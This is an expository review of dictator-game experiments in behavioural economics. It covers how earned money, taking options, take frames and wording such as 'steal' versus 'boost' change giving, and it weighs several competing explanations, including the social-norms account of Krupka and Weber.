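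Two other findings suggest that feeling richer doesn't make people keep their money. In *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, dictators who had doubled their budget by luck gave about 37% of it, compared with about 27% for those whose budget stayed the same, even though people give less when they have earned the money. *Self-interest, sympathy and the origin of endowments* (Cherry and Shogren, 2008) tested whether earned money reduces giving only because dictators have then worked harder than recipients and feel more deserving. Dictators still behaved more selfishly with earned money, which is a problem for any version of the rule based only on relative effort.

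It is also unclear which rule people follow. Alexander Cappelen and his co-authors argued in 2007 that people hold competing ideals of fairness. Some may favour equal shares whatever anyone did, some may want to reward people for how much they produced, and others may want to reward effort but not luck or talent. If two people try equally hard and only one produces any money, the fair split depends on the ideal.

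Ogawa and colleagues created roughly this situation with 96 student dictators in Kyoto. Some dictators took a test of 100 sums and earned up to 1,200 yen (about $11) depending on their score, while the others were given 1,200 yen without taking it. Recipients who took the test got nothing for it, but the dictator learned roughly how well they had done.

| | Recipient did not work | Recipient worked |
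| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictator did not work | gave 17% | gave 28% |
| Dictator worked | gave 11% | gave 10% |

Dictators who had not worked gave more to recipients who had, although the recipients' work had produced no money. They seem to have rewarded effort. But dictators who had worked ignored the same effort. It looks as if some people choose the idea of fairness that suits them. Caring only about who produced the money could explain why the dictators who had worked ignored the recipients' effort, but it would not easily explain why the others rewarded it.

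To check for this, researchers can look at how people divide money among *others*, when they have less to gain from choosing a convenient ideal. Barr, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Economic status and acknowledgement of earned entitlement*, ran a four-person dictator game in Britain and South Africa. In both countries, relatively well-off participants took more account of what the others had started with if the others had earned it. So people don't respect earnings only as an excuse to keep their own, though how strongly they respect them may depend on how well they have done themselves.

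## How much does wording alone change what people give?

Experimenters can also leave the payoffs and the source of the money alone and change only the description. Here are two possible sets of instructions for dividing $10:

- You have $10 and the other person has nothing. You may give them any part of it.
- The other person has $10 and you have nothing. You may take any part of it.

Giving $3 under the first set of instructions has the same result as taking $7 under the second. The second set is a take frame, and researchers often call a dictator game that uses one a taking game.

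People who care only about final payoffs should choose the same division in both versions, even if their preferences have several peaks.

Unlike a taking option, a take frame adds no new outcomes. Recipients tend to get more in a take frame, but they get less when experimenters add a taking option.

### The average effect of a take frame

*Taking games* (Flage, 2024) combines 123 effect sizes (here, the average amounts that groups of dictators left to recipients) from 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions. Dictators left about 35.5% of the money in taking games and 27.5% in the corresponding giving games, a difference of about 80 cents on a $10 pot. This comparison uses 54 pairs of groups, each pair from the same study, so differences between countries or laboratories cannot easily explain the result.

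The effect size is d = 0.26, so the two averages are about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. The standard deviation, which measures how much giving varies between individual dictators, must be about 30% of the pot here. The gap between the averages is therefore much smaller than the typical differences among people who read the same instructions.

Flage's simpler regression gives a wording effect of only about 0.15, or roughly 5% of the pot, when the money is a windfall of ordinary size and the recipient is ordinary. The effect rises to about 0.5 when the recipient is a charity and 0.7 when somebody earned the money.

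The figure for earned money does not measure the effect of wording alone, though, because these experiments also changed who had earned the money. The dictator had earned it in the giving game, and the recipient had earned it in the taking game. One of them is Oxoby and Spraggon's exam experiment, where who had earned the money mattered a great deal. The estimate of 0.15 is therefore a better measure of the effect of wording alone.

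The charity result is more relevant here, although it rests on only six of the 54 comparisons. In one of the experiments, reported in *Charitable Giving* (Keser and Späth, 2021), the money started with either the participant or the charity. Participants could freely decide the final division in both cases, but they donated significantly more when the money started with the charity.

Publication bias probably doesn't explain the average. If researchers had published small experiments only when the effect was large, the small experiments in the data would tend to show larger effects than the big ones. Flage found no sign of this (p = 0.91), and unpublished studies had about the same effect as published ones. A method less sensitive to such bias also produced an estimate of 0.26. Another test, which checks whether too many results are only just significant, also suggested that bias wasn't a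 problem, but it was based on only about 15 significant results.

The results vary a lot. Flage estimates that about 70% of this variation reflects real differences in the effect and the rest is chance. So 0.26 is an average over many different set-ups, and one shouldn't expect the same effect in each.

The effect of the frame did not differ significantly between instructions that used active words such as "take" and those that used neutral words such as "transfer". Flage infers that people were not simply picking up from the word "take" what the experimenter expected of them. This conclusion seems too strong, because only ten comparisons used neutral words and the estimate for them is very imprecise. Taken at face value, that estimate would mean that neutral words remove the whole effect for ordinary recipients and windfall money.

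### Why many experiments find no difference

Of the studies Flage lists, 14 found that people were significantly more generous in the taking game, 3 found the opposite and 16 found no significant difference. At first sight, the effect seems to fail to replicate about half the time.

But many of these experiments were too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. If the true effect is 0.26, an experiment with 50 people in each version has only about a 25% chance of finding a significant difference. With 100 people in each, the chance is still below 50%, and reaching 80% takes about 230 in each. If the true effect is 0.15, reaching 80% takes about 700 in each. About half of the studies in Flage's list had fewer than 100 participants, so we should expect many null results.

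Of the 17 significant results, 14 favour the taking game and 3 point the other way. If the frame had no effect, the split should be about even. Two of the three exceptions come from games in which players could reward or punish each other, and Flage left them out of the average for that reason. The third is based on eight participants.

Opposite effects in different groups can also average out to zero. Chowdhury, Jeon and Saha (2016), in *Gender Differences in the Giving and Taking Variants of the Dictator Game*, found no overall difference between the giving and taking games, but women left recipients notably more in the taking game, while men left slightly less. In an Indonesian experiment that Flage describes, people were slightly less generous in the taking game when they shared no group with the recipient, and clearly more generous when they shared one.

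### Renaming the game

Some null results come from larger samples. In 2013, Anna Dreber and three colleagues published three experiments on wording in the dictator game, one in a laboratory and two online, and found no significant effect in any of them.

In *Prosocial behavior and gender*, Espinosa and Kovářík (2015) reanalysed the largest of the three experiments. The dictators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some read that they were playing a "Giving game" and others a "Keeping game". Espinosa and Kovářík left out everyone who gave more than half, because surprisingly many people did. Among the remaining 663, the name had no significant effect overall (p = 0.93) or on men or women separately. Dreber's team had found the same with everyone included. In another of the experiments, Dreber's team also changed the labels for the actions, again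 without a significant effect.

With 663 people, the experiment had a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26, so it is evidence that the game's name matters less than the average take frame does. This doesn't contradict Flage's result, because changing the name didn't change who held the money at the start.

According to *Do good actions inspire good actions in others?*, several other studies agree that dictators ignore the names of the game and its options. The title of Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020) states a similar finding: *Framing effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Dictator Game*. This contrast fits Fehr and Schmidt's suggestion that a game's name affects what players expect of each other, which doesn't matter to a dictator.

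A few added words can still matter if they tell the dictator something about the recipient. Espinosa and Kovářík also reanalysed an experiment in which 26 dictators read neutral instructions and another 26 read the same instructions with an added sentence saying that the recipient "relies on you". The second group gave more (p = 0.015). The increase was significant only among women, but the difference between the sexes was not significant. The added sentence is a plea on the recipient's behalf, so it is more than a neutral rewording.

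Experimenters can also influence giving without meaning to. *Mine, Ours or Yours?* describes a classroom experiment with three sets of instructions, all standard in dictator games. When the instructions made the task look like dividing a common sum, students gave the recipient 52% on average. When the task looked like a test of generosity, they gave 35%. This 17-point difference is about twice the average effect of a take frame.

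Instructions probably do not matter this much in general. Flage notes that the instructions for giving games in framing research usually describe the money as the dictator's, whereas those for ordinary dictator games more often describe it as a sum to be shared. Yet dictators gave an average of 27.5% in the giving games, and Engel's average for dictator games in general is 28%. The comparison is rough because the averages come from different experiments, but it shows no sign of a 17-point gap.

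### Six verbs for the same choice

It is hard to write a giving game and a taking game that differ in only one word. Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, solved this by removing the intermediate choices. Participants on Mechanical Turk chose whether they or another participant would get $0.50, and whoever wasn't chosen got nothing. In one version the options were to steal from the other participant or not to steal. Other versions replaced "steal" with "take", "demand", "give", "donate" or "boost". The instructions gave the payoffs next to each option, and participants who couldn't say which option paid whom had to leave the study.

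Of the 567 people who remained, 14.1% let the other person have the money. This share ranged from 5.0% with "boost" to 29.5% with "steal". The table shows all six verbs, and its last column comes from a second study, described below. The first study's four percentages between the lowest and highest, and all those in the last column, are approximate because they were calculated from the published regressions.

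| Verb | Let the other person have the money | Moral gap, compared with "boost" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boost | 5.0% | 0 |
| Give | 9% | 0.11 |
| Donate | 12% | 0.16 |
| Demand | 15% | 0.28 |
| Take | 15% | 0.44 |
| Steal | 29.5% | 0.77 |

Seven of the 15 possible pairs of verbs differed significantly, and five of those involve "steal". The other two are "boost" against "demand" and "boost" against "take". With 15 tests, one or two may come out significant by chance. Under a strict correction for this, only "steal" against "boost" and "steal" against "give" remain significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an accusing word makes people more generous, but much weaker evidence about the effects of milder words.

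Results for "give" and "take" did not differ significantly either, which Capraro and Vanzo see as consistent with earlier experiments that found no effect of a take frame. But the generous choice was more common with "take" (15% against 9%). On Flage's scale, this would be an effect of about 0.35, larger than the average for taking games. The study averaged fewer than 100 people per verb, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a large one.

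The word "steal" also implies that the $0.50 belongs to the other participant, whereas the instructions otherwise described the money only as "available". People who refuse to steal may be responding to this hint about ownership as well as to the word's negative connotations.

### Do moral judgements of the words predict the choices?

In their second study, Capraro and Vanzo asked 221 new people to judge the options without making the choice themselves. Participants rated both options for each verb, such as stealing and not stealing, from "extremely wrong" to "extremely right". Capraro and Vanzo converted the answers to a scale from −1 to 1 and calculated

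moral gap = rating of the generous option − rating of the selfish option

For example, if people rate not stealing at 0.7 and stealing at −0.6, the gap is 1.3. The idea is that people will give up the money only if the generous option seems sufficiently better than the selfish one.

The moral gap predicted the choices in the first study well (p < 0.001). For each additional point, the odds of the generous choice were about nine times as high. The table also shows that the six verbs rank in exactly the same order by moral gap as by generosity. If the two were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 720.

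Capraro and Vanzo offer another, much weaker piece of evidence. They compared the verbs two at a time and found that the moral gap predicted the choices at exactly the same significance levels as the verbs themselves. This match was inevitable because each verb has a single value for its moral gap, so in a comparison of two verbs the gap only serves as a label for the verb. Any two different numbers, such as the lengths of the words, would produce the same significance levels.

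One group of people rated the words and another made the choices, so the raters cannot have been justifying their own behaviour. But with only six verbs, other properties of the words could also explain the pattern. For example, "steal" has the largest moral gap, but it also implies most strongly that the money belongs to the other person. Krupka and Weber had earlier linked giving to ratings of social appropriateness in a game with different starting endowments.

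### What recipients choose when they can pick the word

In *Playing with words*, Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales (2021) let recipients choose which of the six verbs a dictator would see. The recipients knew that the dictator would not find out who had chosen the verb. The researchers determined each recipient's pay by matching them with someone from the 2019 experiment who had seen the chosen verb.

The reported test statistics imply that about 28% of the 332 recipients picked "steal", the verb that had produced the most generosity, and only about 10% picked "boost". If they had chosen at random, about 17% would have picked each verb. "Demand" was just as unpopular as "boost", although it had produced about as much giving as "take". So recipients were only somewhat accurate in judging which words would help them.

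Some of them might have picked "steal" for another reason, such as thinking it a more honest description. In a second experiment, 162 recipients could choose only between "steal" and "boost" and then said what they expected the dictator to do. Half of those who picked "steal" expected to get the money, compared with a quarter of those who picked "boost". The actual figures from 2019 were 29.5% and 5.0%. Recipients greatly overestimated their chances of getting the money, but the gap between the two groups' expectations, about 25 percentage points, was close to the actual gap of 24.5.

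In a third experiment, with 177 people, 50% of recipients picked "steal", compared with 30.5% of dictators who chose the wording for their own decision. Capraro and colleagues use this gap of about 20 points to estimate how many people choose the word strategically. They add that some of the gap may come from dictators who picked "boost" because it made a selfish choice easier to justify.

Half of the recipients in the third experiment chose "boost", even though it was the worst of the six words for them. They may not have realised that the wording would matter, or they may not have wanted to accuse anyone of stealing for the sake of 50 cents. The results might also differ if dictators knew who had chosen the word, since a dictator who saw "steal" as an attempt to manipulate them might keep the money in response.

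## Why do these changes affect people?

A good explanation should account for why recipients get less when experimenters add taking options but more when they use a take frame. Researchers have proposed at least six explanations, but several account for only one of these effects.

### Doing what the task seems to be about

Bardsley's preferred explanation is demand characteristics, meaning cues about what the experimenter expects of participants. A person who receives $10 in a laboratory and reads a list of possible gifts may conclude that the study is about giving and that she is supposed to give. If the list also includes amounts she could take, that expectation is less obvious, so fewer people should give, which is what List, Bardsley, and Cappelen and colleagues found.

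Take frames are harder to explain this way. If participants do what the task seems to be about, they should take a lot when the instructions mention only taking, and recipients should end up with less. The explanation could still hold if participants only feel they ought to move some money. With $10 at stake, someone who moves $2 to be cooperative leaves the recipient with $2 in a giving game but $8 in a taking game.

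Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), gave both players $5 and let the dictator give or take up to $5. The most common choice, made by 18 of the 54 dictators, was to do neither, though few should have done so if this explanation is right.

Cues about the purpose of a study probably influence some people. A proper test would measure what participants think the experimenter wants and check whether their choices match. Without that test, one could explain any result by suggesting a cue that fits it.

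### Comparing with the worst option

People often judge an amount by its place in the range on offer. In the ordinary game, giving nothing is the meanest choice. When dictators can take $5, giving nothing is in the middle of the range and may seem almost kind. If dictators judge kindness this way, they should choose lower transfers when the range extends further down.

List's averages fit this idea, since the average choice was about a quarter of the way up the list in each version. But if dictators only picked a place on the list, the largest gifts should also shrink when taking is allowed. *Rarer Actions* (Halliday, 2011) describes an experiment at the University of Cape Town in which they didn't. Dictators could give up to 40 points, and in one version they could also take up to 20. When taking was allowed, the share who gave fell from 65% to 29%, but the largest gift rose from 35 to 40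 points and the average gift among givers rose from 13 to 21. The taking version had only nine givers, and their average may have been higher because people who would have given small amounts stopped giving, but a pure range effect would have lowered the large gifts too.

A range effect also doesn't explain the effect of take frames. Giving $3 out of $10 and taking $7 of the recipient's $10 are both three steps above the most selfish option. Someone who chooses by position and gives $3 in the first game should therefore leave the recipient with $3 in the second.

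### Showing that one is not selfish

Dictators may give to signal that they care about fairness. In the ordinary game, a wholly selfish person keeps everything, so a dictator has to give something to set herself apart. When taking is allowed, a wholly selfish person takes, so a dictator can send the same signal by not taking, without giving away any of her own money.

James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim published a model of such signalling in 2009, in which people care about their own money, about fairness and about how fair others think they are. The model can explain why so many dictators give exactly half. If people regard an even split as the fair choice, someone who would privately prefer to give a little less may still give half, because even a slightly smaller gift would show others that she cares less about fairness.

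There is good evidence that dictators care what others think. Full anonymity reduces giving by about half. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber let dictators skip the game in another experiment, which Krupka and Weber reanalysed. Dictators who skipped it got $10, while the recipient got nothing and never learned of the game. They could have kept the same $10 by playing and giving nothing, but most chose to skip the game, and the average amount shared fell by about half.

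An audience can't fully explain the effect of taking options, though. Giving fell sharply in the Danish experiment, where the dictators were anonymous to everyone.

The dictators may have been signalling to themselves that they weren't selfish. A dictator always knows what she chose, but experimenters can let her avoid learning how her choice affects the recipient. In an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, dictators could click a button to find this out for free. Many didn't click, and selfish choices became more common. This fits the idea that people avoid evidence of their own selfishness.

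Andreoni and Bernheim's model does not by itself explain the effect of take frames. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2008), an earlier version of their paper, Krupka and Weber point out that the model assumes an even split is the fair choice. It makes this assumption whether the dictator reaches an outcome by giving or by taking, so the description should not matter. The 2013 version is more conciliatory, noting that Andreoni and Bernheim accept that what counts as fair may vary between situations, and that measured norms could supply this missing part of their model.

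### Does taking feel worse than giving feels good?

Some economists think that people get a "warm glow" from giving and also care about how much the recipient ends up with. *Taking, giving, and impure altruism in dictator games* (Korenok, Millner and Razzolini, 2014) points out that this could explain List's result if *not taking* felt just like giving.

Suppose a dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with $5. Without taking options, she gives $2 and enjoys the warm glow of having given up $2. When she may take up to $5, she can take $3 and enjoy the same glow, because she has taken $2 less than she could have. Edward Millner told VCU News (2014) that many people had considered List's result impossible to explain, and that he and his colleagues disagreed.

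They then tested whether not taking feels like giving. Dictators divided $20 in five versions of the game, all with the same possible outcomes. The dictator started with the whole $20 in the first version and with less in each later one, until the recipient started with all of it in the last. If not taking feels like giving, recipients should end up with the same amount in every version.

Cox and colleagues list the average amounts recipients received: $4.05, $5.01, $5.61, $6.59 and $6.31. All the differences are significant except the one between the last two. Korenok and colleagues conclude that the "cold prickle" of taking is stronger than the warm glow of giving.

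This explains take frames simply, but it undermines their explanation of List's result, which required the two feelings to be equal. They acknowledge this and agree with List that existing models of social preferences do not fit the data.

A dislike of taking can't explain why some dictators in Botswana apparently switched from giving to doing nothing when taking options were added, either. It makes the new options less attractive, but a gift of $2 still has the same result and produces the same glow.

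### Moral reference points

Cox and colleagues propose a theory that covers both effects. In this theory, every game has a moral reference point, which consists of one amount for each player. If one player's amount goes up and the other's does not, the dictator should leave that player with at least as much as before.

The recipient's amount is what the recipient ends with when the dictator gets as much as possible. The dictator's amount is halfway between what she starts with and what she ends with when the recipient gets as much as possible. In List's ordinary game, the dictator starts with $10 and can end with as little as $5, so her amount is $7.50. The recipient can't end with less than $5, so the recipient's amount is $5. The table applies these definitions to six games.

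| Game | Dictator's amount | Recipient's amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictator has $10, recipient $5; can give up to $5 | $7.50 | $5 |
| Same, but can also take $1 | $7.50 | $4 |
| Same, but can also take up to $5 | $7.50 | $0 |
| Dictator has $10, recipient $0; can give up to $10 | $5 | $0 |
| Both have $5; can give or take up to $5 | $2.50 | $0 |
| Dictator has $0, recipient $10; can take up to $10 | $0 | $0 |

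In the first three games, the recipient's amount falls as taking options are added, so the theory predicts that dictators will leave recipients with less. In the last three, which all have the same possible outcomes, the dictator's amount falls, so the theory predicts that dictators will keep less. Both predictions match the direction of the observed effects.

Strictly, it only makes predictions for dictators whose choice from the larger set of options is also in the smaller set. More than 40% of dictators in List's and Bardsley's taking games took money, which the ordinary game doesn't allow, so it makes no predictions for them. Cox and colleagues therefore ran two experiments of their own.

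In one study, 329 children aged three to seven divided stickers. In the giving version, two children had six stickers each, and the child who decided could give away up to four. In the taking version, she had two and the other child had ten, and she could take up to four. In both versions, she could end up with two to six stickers. Children ended up with 5.03 on average when giving and 4.50 when taking, a significant difference.

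A third version again started with six stickers each, but let the child give or take up to four. Children kept 6.84 on average. They kept significantly more than in the giving version, even when the comparison covered only the outcomes possible in both. Since both versions started with the same split, a dislike of losing one's starting stickers can't explain the difference.

The theory did less well in the other experiment, in which 306 student dictators divided $30. In three of four tests, dictators kept less when the recipient's amount was higher and their own was the same, though one of these results was significant only at the 10% level. In the fourth test, they kept slightly more. The theory also predicts that dictators keep less in a taking version than in a giving version with the same outcomes, but on average they did not in two of three comparisons.

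Cox and colleagues suggest that the dictator's starting money should count for more than half if she earned it, and for less than half if the recipient did. This fits the results of experiments on earnings, but those results also inspired it. Because the theory depends only on starting money and possible payoffs, it can't explain why the word "steal" makes people more generous than "boost", or why so many dictators use an exit that adds no new payoffs.

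### Different norms for different situations

The sixth explanation is that people care about doing what others consider appropriate, and what others consider appropriate depends on the situation. Someone may tip at a coffee shop but not at a fast-food restaurant, even though their generosity hasn't changed.

Krupka and Weber define a social norm as a shared judgement of how appropriate *each* available action is. A norm is therefore a whole list of ratings, and does more than pick out one correct action. If a is an action, the value a person puts on it is

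u(a) = V(π(a)) + γ · N(a)

Here π(a) is the money she ends up with, and V is the value of that money to her. N(a) is the appropriateness of the action, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). The weight γ (gamma) measures how much she cares about appropriateness, and it is zero for someone who cares only about money.

A person with the same weight in both games can give in one and take in the other. The following ratings are invented. The dictator starts with $10, values each dollar at 1 and has a weight of 2. For simplicity, she has only two options in the ordinary game and three when taking is allowed.

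| Transfer | She ends with | Invented rating, no taking | Value | Invented rating, taking allowed | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −$1 | $11 | not possible | | −0.6 | 9.8 |
| $0 | $10 | −0.8 | 8.4 | −0.2 | 9.6 |
| $2.50 | $7.50 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 0.8 | 9.1 |

In the ordinary game, giving $2.50 is worth 7.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 9.1 to her, which is more than the 8.4 from keeping the $10, so she gives. When taking is allowed, people judge keeping the $10 much less harshly, because she could have taken money instead. They also judge taking one dollar less harshly than they judged keeping everything in the ordinary game, so she takes the dollar.

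Without the new ratings, her choice would not change. If keeping the $10 were still rated −0.8 and taking the dollar had the worst possible rating, −1, taking would be worth 11 − 2 = 9.0, and she would still give $2.50.

### How Krupka and Weber measured norms

Using the formula requires real ratings. Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan who did not play the game. These people read about a dictator's situation and rated every possible action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The experimenters then picked one action at random and paid an extra $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in their session.

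This gives raters a reason to report what they think others consider appropriate, even if they disagree. In principle, they could also match each other's answers by some other rule, such as always ticking the same box. The scale had no neutral middle option because everyone might have chosen it.

One group rated a standard game, in which the dictator has $10 and may give any of it away. Another group rated a "bully" game, in which both players have $5 and the dictator may give or take up to $5. In both games, the dictator can end up with anything from $0 to $10, and the recipient gets the rest. The table shows the average ratings for outcomes in which the dictator gets at least half.

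| Dictator and recipient end with | Standard game | Bully game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9 and $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7 and $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6 and $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters judged an even split the most appropriate choice in both games and keeping everything the least appropriate. But they judged every outcome in between more harshly if the dictator had to take money to reach it. For example, they rated giving $4 as somewhat appropriate and taking $1 as somewhat inappropriate, although both leave the recipient with $4.

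Krupka and Weber predicted from these ratings that more dictators would split evenly in the bully game. They also predicted that, of the dictators who left the recipient with less than half, a larger share would take everything, because someone who thinks a small theft is nearly as bad as a big one has little reason to take only part of the money.

### How well the ratings predicted choices

They tested this with 106 other students, whose choices were anonymous even to the experimenters, and the first prediction was right. The average recipient got $2.46 in the standard game and $3.11 in the bully game. Excluding nine dictators who gave away more than half, 17% split the money evenly in the standard game and 37% did in the bully game.

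The evidence for the second is weaker. Among dictators who left the recipient with less than $5, 40% kept everything in the standard game and 52% in the bully game. The difference is significant in Krupka and Weber's regression (p = 0.03), but a simple comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.3. Among all dictators, the share who kept everything was almost the same in the two games (31% and 30%). In the bully game, fewer people left the recipient with $1 to $4 and more split evenly. The cold prickle and moral reference points also predict this shift, so the bully game doesn't show that norms are the better explanation.

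Krupka and Weber also estimated from the choices that the average dictator would give up $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. These two ratings are two points apart on the scale, so each point is worth about $2.83. For a dictator who values appropriateness exactly this much, keeping everything in the standard game is worth 10 − 2.83 × 0.80, or about 7.7, and an even split is worth about 7.5. In the bully game, keeping everything is worth about 7.5 and an even split about 7.6. She would therefore keep everything in the standard game and split the money evenly in the bully game.

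But if each dollar is equally valuable, as the estimate assumes, no weight makes it best to give $1 to $4 in the standard game. People whose weight is below a certain level should keep everything, and everyone else should split evenly. Yet 46% of the dictators gave $1 to $4. Krupka and Weber's statistical model can fit these gifts only because it also allows for random variation in choices. Fehr and Schmidt's formula had the same problem with intermediate gifts, and a similar fix might work here. If each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before, a dictator loses less by giving away the first dollar or two, so a small gift can be worthwhile.

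Norms explain the exit from the dictator game better than the competing explanations do. Raters gave quietly leaving with $10 an average of −0.07, compared with −0.80 for playing and keeping the $10. People evidently see these actions as quite different, even though each player ends up with the same money either way. The ratings also fit List's experiment. Giving nothing got −0.75 in his ordinary game but only −0.26 when the dictator could have taken $1, while the ratings for giving half or more hardly changed. So something like a range effect exists, but mainly in how people judge the less generous choices.

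### Do the ratings replicate?

Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the rating study with 751 people, chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and politics. They found the same main result. With the original method, participants rated outcomes that left the dictator with more than half as 0.22 points less appropriate in the bully game, compared with about 0.19 in the original study.

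About half of the people who used this method misunderstood the task at first, and had to try again until they answered a question about it correctly. The task is confusing because the instructions ask what you believe is appropriate, but the bonus depends on what others say. Huffman and colleagues also tried asking people what is socially appropriate, without a bonus. Fewer than 10% misunderstood this, and the gap between the two games was almost twice as large (0.43). These ratings also predicted behaviour best, though only by a small margin.

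However, the behaviour came from the same 106 students from 2013. The replication therefore confirms that people judge taking more harshly, but provides no new evidence that these judgements affect what dictators do.

Another possibility is that selfish people call selfishness acceptable to excuse themselves, so the ratings match their behaviour without having caused it. Krupka and Weber's raters had made no choice to excuse, but people who have played the game might answer differently. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014), dictators, recipients and uninvolved people rated the standard game, and their ratings did not differ significantly for any action. Each group had only 38 people, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. But there was no sign that dictators rated selfish choices more leniently, as they gave keeping everything −0.86,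 slightly worse than the −0.81 from people who had not played.

People seem to adjust their personal opinions more easily. Erkut and colleagues mention an experiment by Rustichini and Villeval in which people who had acted against their own view of fairness later changed that view to match what they had done. Asking people what *others* consider appropriate may avoid this problem.

### Do people punish according to these norms?

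If norms matter, people should be willing to enforce them. In Halliday's experiment in Cape Town, a third person could punish the dictator. The dictator had 80 points to divide, and each of the three players also received 20 points for showing up. The third person had another 40 points and could spend any of them on punishment. Each point spent took three from the dictator. The third person decided how many points to spend for each possible transfer before learning which one the dictator had made.

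In the game without taking, the most selfish choice was to give nothing, and third parties spent an average of 5.7 points punishing it. When taking was allowed, they spent 8.7 points punishing dictators who took all 20 of the recipient's points, but only 4.3 punishing those who gave nothing. Third parties thus treated giving nothing as a lesser offence when the dictator could have done worse, as in the ratings.

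Only 35 third parties took part in the first version and 30 in the second, and the share who punished a dictator for giving nothing did not differ significantly between them. The only significant difference was in how many punished dictators who gave the full 40 points, which was 40% when taking was allowed and 11% when it wasn't. Norms can't easily explain this. Halliday considers spite and a dislike of inequality, among other motives, but can't tell which is right. The difference may also be due to chance, because he made ten such comparisons, and the probability that at least one would be significant at the 1% level is about 10% even if nothing had changed.

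The punishment was also too weak to make taking unprofitable. A dictator who took 20 points instead of giving nothing lost about 13 more points to punishment on average, so she still gained about 7 points. Dictators who didn't take points must have had other reasons or expected harsher punishment.

### Can norms explain anything at all?

A common objection to explanations based on norms is that they can fit any result, since researchers can always say afterwards that the norm allowed low giving or demanded high giving. In the invented example, different numbers could have produced almost any choice. The formula is informative only if researchers measure the ratings independently of the choices and keep the weight fixed across games.

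Krupka and Weber largely meet the first condition. They derived their predictions for the bully game from the ratings and tested them on different people. For List's experiment and the exit experiment, they collected the ratings after the results were known. The raters were not told these results, but Krupka and Weber knew them when they chose which experiments to include.

The second condition is harder to meet. Krupka and Weber used the weights from their own experiment to predict choices in the other two. They correctly predicted how behaviour would change between versions, but overestimated how fairly people would behave in List's experiment. When they estimated the weights separately for each experiment, dictators were willing to pay $5.66 for appropriate behaviour in Krupka and Weber's own experiment and $5.68 in the one with the exit, but only $2.67 in List's. Given the reported margins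 of error, the lower figure in List's experiment is unlikely to be due to chance.

Krupka and Weber suggest that the weight depends on the stakes, since they treat List's game as being about $5 and the others as being about $10. That is plausible, because acting very inappropriately with $5 may be less bad than doing so with $10. But if the weight can change with the stakes, researchers need a rule for how it changes, or they can again adjust it to fit the results. A stricter test would be to collect ratings for a new game, publish a prediction using a weight estimated from earlier games, and only then let people play.

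Even accurate ratings would not explain why people consider one action worse than another, but the other theories may help. Raters may excuse a dictator who gives nothing because she could have taken money, as a range effect suggests, or condemn her for taking because the recipient held the money first, as moral reference points suggest. The cold prickle of taking may partly be the discomfort of breaking a norm. To separate these possibilities, experimenters would need games in which the theories predict different ratings as well as different choices.

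## Are the same people generous across settings and over time?

In List's experiment, the average transfer fell sharply once dictators could take money. Generosity could still be a personal trait, because everybody may transfer less when they can take while those who gave the most before still transfer the most. Similarly, a class can do worse on a hard exam than on an easy one while the best students stay at the top. Psychologists use the term "rank-order stability" for the degree to which people who give more than others in one setting also do so in another.

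### Averages and rankings

Any transfer can be split into five parts:

transfer = overall mean + person effect + setting effect + person-by-setting effect + noise

The overall mean is the average transfer over all people and all versions of the game. The person effect is how much more or less someone transfers than other people do, averaged across versions. The setting effect is how much a version raises or lowers the average transfer. The person-by-setting effect is how far someone's reaction to a version differs from other people's. For example, someone may give a lot in the ordinary game but also take a lot when she can. Noise is whatever would change if the same person played the same version again.

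Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara play the ordinary dictator game and then a version in which they can also take money from the other player. The table shows two possible results.

| | Ordinary game | Can take, order kept | Can take, order reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | $1 | −$2 | $0 |
| Ben | $2 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Cara | $3 | $0 | −$2 |
| Average | $2 | −$1 | −$1 |

The average falls by $3 in both cases. If the order stays the same, everyone transfers $3 less, so there are no person-by-setting effects, and the person effects are −$1, $0 and $1. If the order reverses, each person averages 50 cents over the two games, so all the person effects are zero and, leaving noise aside, the differences between Ann and Cara are entirely person-by-setting effects. The correlation between the two games, which can range from −1 to 1, is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

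List and Bardsley had each dictator play only one version. In this example, they would have seen transfers of $1, $2 and $3 in one group and −$2, −$1 and $0 in the other, whichever case was true. No analysis of such data can show whether people kept their order, because that requires the same people to play both versions.

### The same children with and without taking

In *Prosociality in variants of the dictator game* (Bonan, Burlacu and Galliera, 2023), 278 primary-school children in El Salvador each divided ten tokens between themselves and an unknown recipient. The child and the recipient also started with five tokens each, and tokens could be exchanged for prizes. In one version, the child could also take the recipient's five tokens.

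The share of children who gave fell from 91% to 79%, so at least 70% of the children gave in both versions. The average transfer fell from 4.09 tokens to 2.77. Many children split the ten tokens evenly both times.

The standard deviation of the transfers roughly doubled, from 1.67 tokens to 3.39. It would have stayed the same if every child had transferred 1.3 tokens less, so the children must have changed their transfers by different amounts. They could still have kept the same order, because the spread also grows if the children who gave least at first cut their transfers the most.

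Children who scored higher on tests of reasoning and self-control gave more in the ordinary game, and their average transfer did not change significantly when they could also take. Children with lower scores transferred significantly less when they could take. The taking option therefore widened the gap between the two groups, although the ranking of children within each group may still have changed.

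Bonan and colleagues also varied how many tokens the child started with. When children could take tokens, recipients ended up with 37% to 39% of all the tokens on average, whether the child started with two, five or eight. Most children chose about the same division each time.

The children made all these decisions in about 15 minutes, so some may have remembered their earlier choices and tried to be consistent. The ordinary game also always came first, so repetition may explain part of the fall in giving.

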